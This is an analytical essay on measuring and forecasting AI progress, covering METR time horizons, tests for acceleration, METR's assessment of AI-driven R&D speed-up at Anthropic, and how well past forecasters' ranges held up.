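Even if every measurement were perfect, no one would know whether equal steps on a capability scale represent equal amounts of ability. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30, but nothing comparable guarantees that going from a 1-hour to a 2-hour time horizon is the same improvement as going from 10 hours to 20.

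The choice of scale can change the shape of a trend. If horizons in four successive years are 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the yearly gains are 2, 4 and 8 hours, so progress is accelerating. On a base-2 log scale the values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so progress is steady. Taking the natural log of those values gives 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39, so progress is slowing. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and the data alone cannot show which one measures ability.

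A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* used METR's own results to show that small differences in success rate can correspond to large differences in horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 75% of the tasks, GPT-5 on 70% and OpenAI's o3 on 66%, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. He doubted that a person who solved 75% of the tasks would be three times as good an engineer as one who solved 65%. Taking hours literally also gives odd results for AI progress. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12, so one version update would count as more progress than everything before it.

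One of the original METR paper's authors replied that a log scale fits how people think about tasks. A task usually consists of several simpler ones, as buying groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving home, so each step up in complexity multiplies the time. He also didn't expect a doubled horizon to make an AI feel twice as good, because users would step in half as often but face more code and more complicated mistakes each time. He guessed that on tasks much longer than the AI's horizon, a doubling might speed up work by a factor of only about 1.2.

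Nguyen and Fithian's results give some support to the log scale. On their ability scale, each step multiplies an AI's odds of success by the same factor on every task, and METR's log horizons follow that scale almost exactly. But the steps are equal only in their effect on the odds of solving METR's tasks. Epoch AI's index has the same limitation, and a formula with a different curve relating ability to the chance of success would space the models differently.

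The kind of task can also change along the scale. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, while longer ones require many. If a ten-step task succeeds only when every step does, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% raises that of the whole task from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement in single steps could therefore look like a speed-up once the best models move on to longer tasks. There is some evidence against a large effect in METR's data. A reader of the LessWrong essay removed the single-step tasks and found that average success still fell by about the same amount with each doubling of task length.

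METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. The tests therefore change along with the models, so a forecaster can't always tell whether a bend in the trend came from the models or the tests.

This objection need not undermine forecasts of when the horizon will reach 167 hours, because the target is on the same scale as the data. Those forecasts require the trend to continue on that scale, but they don't require each doubling to represent the same gain in ability. Claims that AI itself is improving faster than before do require equal gains. Money and hours of labor saved have fixed units, but they also depend on prices and on how quickly companies adopt AI.

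## Whether the data can tell steady growth from acceleration

Forecasters who accept a capability scale and the scores on it can still disagree about whether growth is speeding up. The recent record fits at least four descriptions:

- Steady growth: frontier models follow one straight line, and the recent fast ones are chance deviations from it.
- A one-time jump: some improvement lifted the line, which then continues at its old slope.
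- A lasting change of pace: growth moved to a higher rate and will stay there.
- Continuing acceleration: the growth rate keeps rising, as it would if better AI kept speeding up AI research.

### How much bend a short record can hide

Take twelve frontier models, spaced evenly over three years, whose time horizons doubled 2.8 times a year on average. Suppose they scatter around the trend by 0.6 doublings, as in METR's long-run fit. To test for a bend, a forecaster adds a squared term to the line:

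y = a + b·t + c·t²

The growth rate is now b + 2ct, so it changes by 2c every year. The standard error of c is

SE(c) = s / √Σqᵢ²

where s is the scatter and qᵢ is the part of tᵢ² that a straight line cannot reproduce. For these twelve models it comes to 0.22. The estimate of c therefore has to reach 0.44 before it is two standard errors from zero. With c at 0.44, growth rises from 1.5 doublings a year at the start of the record to 4.1 at the end, so the doubling time shrinks from eight months to three. Even a bend that large would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because of chance.

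Over the three years, this curve stays within about 0.6 doublings of the best-fitting straight line. Two years after the last model, it is 5 doublings above the line, so its horizon is 32 times as long as the line's.

Searching for a sudden break raises a different problem, because the forecaster usually picks the break's date after seeing the data. The eight invented quarters from the random-walk example averaged 1 doubling per quarter. The table shows them split at every possible point.

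| Break after quarter | Average growth before | Average growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Depending on where the break is placed, the same series can show the growth rate nearly tripling or falling by more than half. The most extreme changes come from breaks near the ends, where one side has only a single quarter of data. A forecaster who searches for the most striking break will tend to find one of these, and the usual error formulas don't account for the search. Two remedies are to choose the break from outside information, such as a known change in training methods, and to test each curve on data not used to fit it.

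### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI used both remedies on four measures of capability to find out whether progress had sped up since 2023. The measures were the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a log scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Formula for the score | Growth rate over time |
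|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
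| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The time horizon is on a log scale, so even the single straight line means exponential growth in hours, and the exponential curve means double-exponential growth.

The researchers compared the curves by how well they forecast. They fitted each curve to the earliest four or five models, predicted all the later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. The first forecasts started from January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The researchers decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after each forecast began.

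They also checked whether the top ranking depended on a few data points. They reranked the curves after dropping each model in turn or, for daily data, each block of 10% of the days. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined a set of best performers.

The reasoning split did best on three of the measures (the ECI, time horizons and mathematics). Reasoning models started from a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves with rising growth rates also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. These conclusions held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models, the main numbered releases of three companies, or either of two daily series.

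WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies have aimed little of their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a break in the trend.

Epoch AI's result is stronger evidence of a change than a good fit to past data would be, because a flexible curve that had only followed the noise would have forecast badly. But the same models and the same switch to reasoning drive all three measures, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. Calling the change a switch to reasoning is also imprecise, because over the same few months companies began using more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning in training, and the data cannot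 separate these causes. Most importantly, the best curve shows one change of pace followed by steady growth. The six-month test is too short to rule out curves that keep bending, and several of those were also among the best performers.

The date of the change is uncertain too. Another analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates a 90% speedup in the growth of the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40% speedup in the growth of METR's time horizon to October 2024. A LessWrong commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* judged from the plot that the break in the time-horizon trend could lie anywhere up to about the middle of 2024.

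### Slope ratios in Anthropic's model reports

Anthropic uses a simpler method to look for acceleration in its own index, the AECI. According to the notes on the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each side and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

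The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, gave the ratio for different breaks:

| Break at | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows. The later slope more than doubles because only the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come after the second break. At 67.4 points a year, the index gains about 11 points in that time. A one-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the slope by 6 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about 45 points a year.

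Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above a trend line fitted to the company's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which is within the error bars, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line. The slope ratio is calculated only from record-setting models, so it excludes Opus 4.7, which was close to the old trend but scored lower than Mythos Preview.

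This does not show that Mythos Preview was a fluke. It was probably larger than the Opus models, and a new size of model could raise the frontier once without changing how fast each line improves. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, and said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. With only one such model, we cannot tell a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace, whatever the slope ratio.

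### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More models arrived over the following months, most importantly ones that Anthropic had not released. METR staff examined the company's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

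METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the statistical assumptions. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The top of this range is close to the top of the confidence interval, but the bottom is far below 1.5 and would mean almost no acceleration.

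METR reached its broader conclusion by judgement, using the interviews and internal data as well as the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They had expected a smaller speed-up. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power, so they thought a marked acceleration would take a remarkable increase in other inputs.

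The trend looks different without unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, so that it could put them on the same timeline as public ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it had data on newer, unreleased models. These models also made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump at Mythos Preview, since several models in a row had kept up the faster rate.

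Epoch AI's index of public models shows much less change. It rose about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Slopes through two points are crude, and the two indices use different benchmarks. Still, the public scores alone give little reason to think that progress has sped up since 2025.

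Slow earlier growth raises the ratio of Anthropic's recent growth rate to its earlier one. METR suspected that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration would be Anthropic catching up. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier rate was really 36% higher than measured, that alone would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4.

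METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled, 80% means that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, better models should speed up progress again, but if a better training method caused it, the pace might return to its old rate once the company had used up the gains.

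Staff surveys provide little evidence about the share. In informal Slack polls, employees reported that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Such gains may not speed up overall progress by the same factor, because ten quick experiments can yield nothing and a company that writes code faster still has to wait for training runs.

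METR also listed reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, more automation could speed up research again, and the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world use. On the other hand, the index concentrates on tasks that a computer can check, and Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

Readers cannot evaluate most of this themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. METR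 acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the disagreement.

The uncertainty matters because a doubling of the pace is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the data cannot settle whether the factor is above or below 2.

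### Steady growth at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. Both reports can be right, because each company chose its own benchmarks and baseline and has its own models to help with research. If Anthropic started from a slow period, its later pace could match one that Google DeepMind had kept up throughout. A ratio of growth rates therefore doesn't show which company is improving faster.

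Differences between companies can also make the combined record accelerate even when no company has sped up. Suppose one company leads by 10 points and gains 12 points a year, while a second gains 20. The frontier rises 12 points a year for 15 months, until the second company takes the lead, and then 20 points a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualized 8-fold in 2026 as Anthropic's share increased.

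This effect cannot explain METR's figure of 1.9, because that figure compares Anthropic with its own past. It could explain some of the breaks in frontier-wide measures such as the ECI. A forecaster can check this by fitting each company's models separately, although that leaves even fewer points per trend line.

### The argument over curves that keep steepening

Forecasters disagree most about whether acceleration will continue, because that assumption makes their forecast dates earlier than any other does. Sceptics hold that a superexponential fit to METR's 50% time horizons deserves little weight, perhaps no more than 5%, as long as AI is not yet speeding up its own development. Moss compared four trend shapes and found no meaningful difference between them, which supports the sceptics.

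Sceptics can point to a historical example. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall that three researchers in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. The curve became infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has passed with the population still finite.

A simple model of tasks also shows how steady improvement could produce exponential growth and nothing faster. Suppose a task of length n consists of n subtasks of random difficulty, and the AI has to manage the hardest one. Let the AI's skill be the highest of m random draws from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if the largest of all m + n draws is one of its own. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of success is

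p = m / (m + n) = 1 / (1 + n/m)

This is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a horizon of m. The logarithm of m behaves like an Elo rating, the score that ranks chess players by their results. If the rating rises by the same amount every year, as ratings of chess programs roughly have since 2007, the horizon grows exponentially. The horizon grows faster than exponentially only if the rating accelerates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope is close to 1, which is consistent with the model, but other models of failure explain the data about as well.

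The AI Futures Project's forecasters largely accept the point about past data. One of them replied that the group included a superexponential option mainly for conceptual reasons, since existing measurements could hardly distinguish it from an exponential. The main conceptual reason is the argument about general skills on long tasks, which is also the basis for the group's difficulty parameter. The forecasters had considered a curve that switched from exponential to superexponential at some point, but thought it rather ad hoc.

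Their other argument is that an AI better than people at every task length must have an infinite horizon. This argument is weaker under METR's definition, because the horizon depends only on the AI's own success rate, not on a person's. Suppose an AI is better than people at every task length, and it succeeds on 40% of ten-year projects while people succeed on 30%. Its 50% horizon is still shorter than ten years.

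Feedback from AI to AI research is a stronger reason to expect continuing acceleration, and the sceptics' 5% leaves it out. METR's assessment is the best public evidence that this feedback has become large. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information arrived. One company's scores over one year cannot show that the feedback will grow, however. Continuing acceleration requires each generation of AI to help more than the last, by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. A constant amount of AI assistance would produce a lasting increase in the pace of progress, but not continuing acceleration.

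### When self-accelerating progress becomes visible

Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need to recognize such feedback. In their model, improvements to software arrive at random times. Each one multiplies software quality by a fixed factor, 1 + h, and better software makes the next improvement arrive sooner. The rate of arrival after k improvements is

q_k = q_0 · e^(kℓ), where ℓ = ε·ln(1 + h)

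Here q_0 is the starting rate and ε measures the strength of the feedback after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If ε is zero, the rate stays constant and progress is exponential. If ε is positive, the rate rises so fast that infinitely many improvements would arrive in a finite time, which the researchers call an explosion. They use ε = 0.39 as an illustration.

The observer watches n improvements arrive and then decides once between constant and accelerating rates. The accelerating rate differs from the constant one by ℓ after one improvement, 2ℓ after two, and so on. The evidence therefore accumulates roughly as ℓ² times the sum of the first n squares, which grows as ℓ²n³. To make either kind of mistake at most 5% of the time, the observer needs about

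n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

improvements when ℓ is small. The table applies the formula with ε at 0.39 and gives the expected share of the original wait that remains at the moment of decision.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Share of the expected wait remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 130 | about 60% |
| 10% | about 29 | about 35% |
| 100% | 8 or 9 | about 10% |

An observer can spot the acceleration while most of the wait is still ahead if progress consists of many small improvements, but only near the end if it comes in a few large steps. For example, with a starting doubling time of 4.5 months and improvements that each double software quality, the average wait is 19 months, and less than 2 months remain after the ninth improvement.

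Li and colleagues chose assumptions that favor the observer, who knows the starting rate, knows how strong any acceleration would be, and sees every improvement on the day it happens. They also assume that the feedback begins at the start of the record. Their calculation suggests that an observer who had to estimate the starting rate would need 1.59 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown and could be arbitrarily weak, no test on a fixed number of improvements can guarantee a low error rate.

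Forecasters outside the companies see a handful of major releases a year, many of which combine hundreds of improvements. Within this model, no statistic computed from a coarser version of the record can do better than the ideal observer. Other information can help, such as records of who did which research and how much computing power it took. METR had access to evidence of this kind at Anthropic, and most of what the company redacted was such evidence.

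The model also shows why the date of an explosion is hard to forecast even for someone sure that one is coming. Using an illustrative range of feedback strengths based on published estimates, the researchers found a 74% chance that the feedback was strong enough for an explosion. Among those cases, the median wait was 17 months, but 7% took more than ten years. The average wait is infinite because some cases have feedback barely above the critical strength.

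If an improvement helps research only after a fixed delay, however short, the model no longer produces an explosion, in which progress becomes infinite in a finite time. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of software quality would still double about every six months, which is much faster than exponential growth. A forecaster can therefore reject the hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, and still expect progress to keep accelerating. Li and colleagues use all these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not to forecast AI.

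### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

Future scores are a fairer test than past ones because forecasters can now fix the break at October 2025 before seeing them. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope of Anthropic's index is 15.5 points a year before and 28.8 after. Continuing acceleration could be modeled as a slope that starts at 28.8 and rises by 15 points a year every year. A gap of 5 points between two predictions would exceed the error on a typical score, since Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4 around an estimate of 154.

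| Comparison | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Time until the gap is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump or lasting change of pace | 6.7 points | 13.3 points | 4 to 5 months |
| Lasting change of pace or continuing acceleration | 1.9 points | 7.5 points | about 10 months |

Scores from two or three more frontier models could therefore show in the spring of 2027 whether Anthropic's faster pace has lasted. It would take until the autumn to show whether the pace is still rising. Both dates assume that the index keeps its scale and that scores on its benchmarks still differ among the strongest models. Outsiders would also need scores for unreleased models. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own rate of progress in the coming weeks.

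It would take longer to tell steady growth from acceleration using time horizons. METR's November 2026 figures are a 27-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the doubling time shrank by 10% at each doubling, the horizon after a year would be 1.4 times as long as under steady growth, a difference smaller than the typical error in one model's horizon. It would be twice as long after about 15 months, in early 2028. By then the horizon would be about 480 hours even under steady growth, and one person's attempt at a task that long would cost METR at least $24,000. Under acceleration, the horizon would become infinite 21 months after that.

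Evidence on causes could arrive sooner than evidence on the shape of the curve. If AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's speed-up, indices for other companies with models of similar strength should also bend upward, and a steady rate at Google DeepMind through 2027 would count against that explanation. If growth in computing power slowed, a proportional slowdown in progress would support the forecasters who tie capability to compute, and an unchanged pace would point to gains from AI research assistance. If progress sped up as much on tests of open-ended work as on tests that a computer can grade, the acceleration would be harder to attribute to companies training on checkable tasks.

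## How ranges are reported, and whether outcomes fell inside them

If about 90% of later outcomes fall inside a method's 90% ranges, people have a reason to trust the method, whatever they think of its assumptions. But this test works only for ranges meant to predict future scores, and many published ranges describe something else.

### What a published range covers

A forecast is uncertain because of measurement error, error in the growth rate, future random variation and doubt about the shape of the curve. The table shows whether each of five published ranges accounts for each of these sources.

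| Published range | Measurement error | Growth-rate error | Future variation | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | Yes | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| METR: doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*: one-month horizon, late 2028 to early 2031 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
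| Moss: 125-year horizon on a linear trend, June 2031 to October 2033 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lifland: Automated Coder, mid-2027 to 2085 | By judgment | By judgment | By judgment | By judgment |

Moss and Lifland were forecasting nearly the same milestone, since Lifland thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of about 125 years. Moss's range is a little over two years wide and Lifland's is almost 60, even though Moss's is a 95% range and Lifland's only an 80% one. Moss assumed a straight line, while Lifland allowed for other shapes, for mistakes in his model and for shortages that might slow progress.

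METR's assessment of Anthropic gave a computed range for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, and a range based on judgment, roughly 1.3 to 3. The second range accounts for more sources of uncertainty, but METR stated no probability for it, so nobody can score its coverage. Mowshowitz summarized it as "CI ~1.3x-3x", which makes a judgment look like a calculated interval.

### When the tasks run out

For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least 16 hours" meant that METR's central estimate had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. Most readers would take the phrase as a lower bound, and those who forget the interval would rule out a 10-hour horizon, which METR's data allow.

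Results like this are hard to use for scoring forecasts. If a forecaster had given a range of 4 to 12 hours, METR's data could not show whether the true horizon was inside it.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers questions that OpenAI's model has to answer without writing out its reasoning first. It faced the same problem, because Astra had reached the maximum useful score on ten of the shorter benchmarks and the set had no long tasks to bring the curve down. The analysts added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate by a factor of eight, from 150 minutes to about 19, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. The assumption is stated, so readers can try a different one.

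Measuring at a higher success rate can also postpone the problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that Mythos Preview had exceeded the range of METR's tasks only at the 50% level, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, well within that range. At 3.6 months per doubling, an 80% horizon would grow from 4 hours to 16 in about seven months. However, 80% horizons depend more on the choice of curve, as Barry found for Claude Opus 4.6.

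### What news reports leave out

In January 2026, one of the 2025 paper's authors wrote in a METR note that METR meant its error bars literally. News reports often include only part of the range. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave the central estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and the upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise. It left out the lower limit of 1 hour 49 minutes. The Decoder also reported that the test covered only 14 samples, but that was the number of tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, in a set of about 170.

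Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported in February that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. That figure, from the 2025 paper, was the doubling time for the length of tasks, not for ability in general. METR had published faster estimates in January, and it corrected its estimate for Opus 4.6 six days after the story appeared.

Marcus complained that the alarm on social media over Mythos Preview ignored two limits of METR's chart, its 50% success rate and its restriction to software tasks. Both affect what we can conclude from a forecast, but error bars don't reflect them.

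### Scoring a range

Coverage cannot be the only test of a forecaster's ranges, because a forecaster who always predicts between zero and a billion hours will have perfect coverage. Useful ranges also need sharpness, which means being narrow. The interval score combines the two. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome x with probability 1 − α, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the range)

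The distance is zero if x is inside the range, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the range adds 20 points to the score.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% range of 2 to 4 doublings for next year and another gives 0 to 6. If the outcome is 3 doublings, they score 2 and 6, the widths of their ranges, and the narrower forecast does better because lower scores are better. If the outcome is 5, the first range misses by 1 doubling, so the first forecaster scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22, while the second still scores 6.

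The penalty of 2/α gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the range they actually believe. Raising the upper end of a 90% range by a small amount always worsens the score by that amount, but it reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount when the outcome lies above the range. The change therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above the range is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance below it and a 5% chance above it.

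For time horizons, it makes sense to compute the score in doublings. If it were computed in hours, a forecast that was half the true value would be off by 1 hour for a two-hour horizon and by 100 hours for a 200-hour one, so forecasts for the latest dates would dominate the average.

### How little a few outcomes prove

Suppose a forecaster publishes five 90% ranges and all five contain the outcome. If the ranges have 90% coverage and the outcomes are independent, this happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the ranges are too narrow and have only 70% coverage, it still happens 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

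| Outcomes, all inside | True coverage 90% | True coverage 70% | True coverage 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

A forecaster with 20 independent outcomes could judge their 90% ranges too narrow if 15 or fewer outcomes fell inside them. Ranges that truly had 90% coverage would fail this test about 4% of the time, and ranges with 70% coverage would fail it about 76% of the time. Few AI forecasters have 20 resolved ranges, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

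An outcome outside a 95% range is stronger evidence about the range's true coverage than an outcome inside it. An outcome outside is 10 times as likely at 50% coverage as at 95%, while an outcome inside is only 1.9 times as likely at 95% coverage as at 50%.

### METR's 2025 trend after twenty months

METR's first published trend is now old enough to check. In March 2025, the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours. The table starts from one hour and applies different doubling times to the twenty months between the two reports.

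| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 249 days (slow end of METR's interval) | 5.5 hours |
| 7 months (METR's central estimate) | 7 hours |
| 171 days (fast end of METR's interval) | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 104 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 58 hours |

The measured 27 hours is more than double what the fast end of the interval implies. Going from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months corresponds to a doubling time of about 128 days, which is between the doubling times of METR's two trends.

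METR measured the 27 hours on new and harder tasks, so the comparison mixes two scales. The outcome would be 12 hours on the old scale if the new tasks inflated the horizon by a factor of about 2.3. That is large but possible, since METR's January 2026 revision lowered one early GPT-4 model's horizon by the same factor.

METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 on the original task set, so its result can be compared with the range without a change of tasks. The model came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by which time the central trend implied 2.4 hours and the fast end 3 hours. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes, again above the range. But the interval for Opus 4.5 started at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this result, taken by itself, could have been measurement error.

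METR's interval was also not a prediction interval, so it did not account for future variation in progress. If progress is a random walk with a volatility of 1 doubling a year, the standard deviation of the forecast error is √(τ + τ²/T), where τ is the 1.67 years of the forecast and T is the six years of data. This gives 1.46 doublings and a 95% range for November 2026 of 1 hour to about 53 hours, which includes the outcome. Any volatility above about 0.65 doublings a year would have produced a range that included it.

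The interval score adds a range's width to a penalty for missing the outcome, so lower is better. Treated as a 95% forecast, METR's interval was 1.1 doublings wide and missed by 1.2 doublings, with a penalty of 40 points per doubling, for a score of about 49. The random-walk range scores 5.7. If the horizon had reached 7 hours instead, METR's interval would have scored 1.1 and the random walk still 5.7. The random-walk range scored better on the actual outcome, but it ran from no progress to a 53-fold increase, which is too wide to help much with planning.

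### What human forecasters expected

People who forecast by judgment have a longer record. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. A year later, two of the four outcomes were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The median forecast for MATH, a set of competition problems, was 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. For MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the result 67.5%. Progress on a test of robustness was slower than forecast. If the ranges had been calibrated and the outcomes independent, two or more misses out of four would have happened about 5% of the time.

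In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and experts in fields such as AI. Three years later it compared their forecasts with results up to mid-2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to AI doing as well as it did.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
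| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts.

One survey's forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected them from 421 people, most of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2040. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

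| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
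| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If the forecasts were unbiased and independent, four or more of the five results would be above the median 19% of the time, so the benchmark results show no clear bias. Comparing results with the median forecast cannot show whether people's ranges were wide enough.

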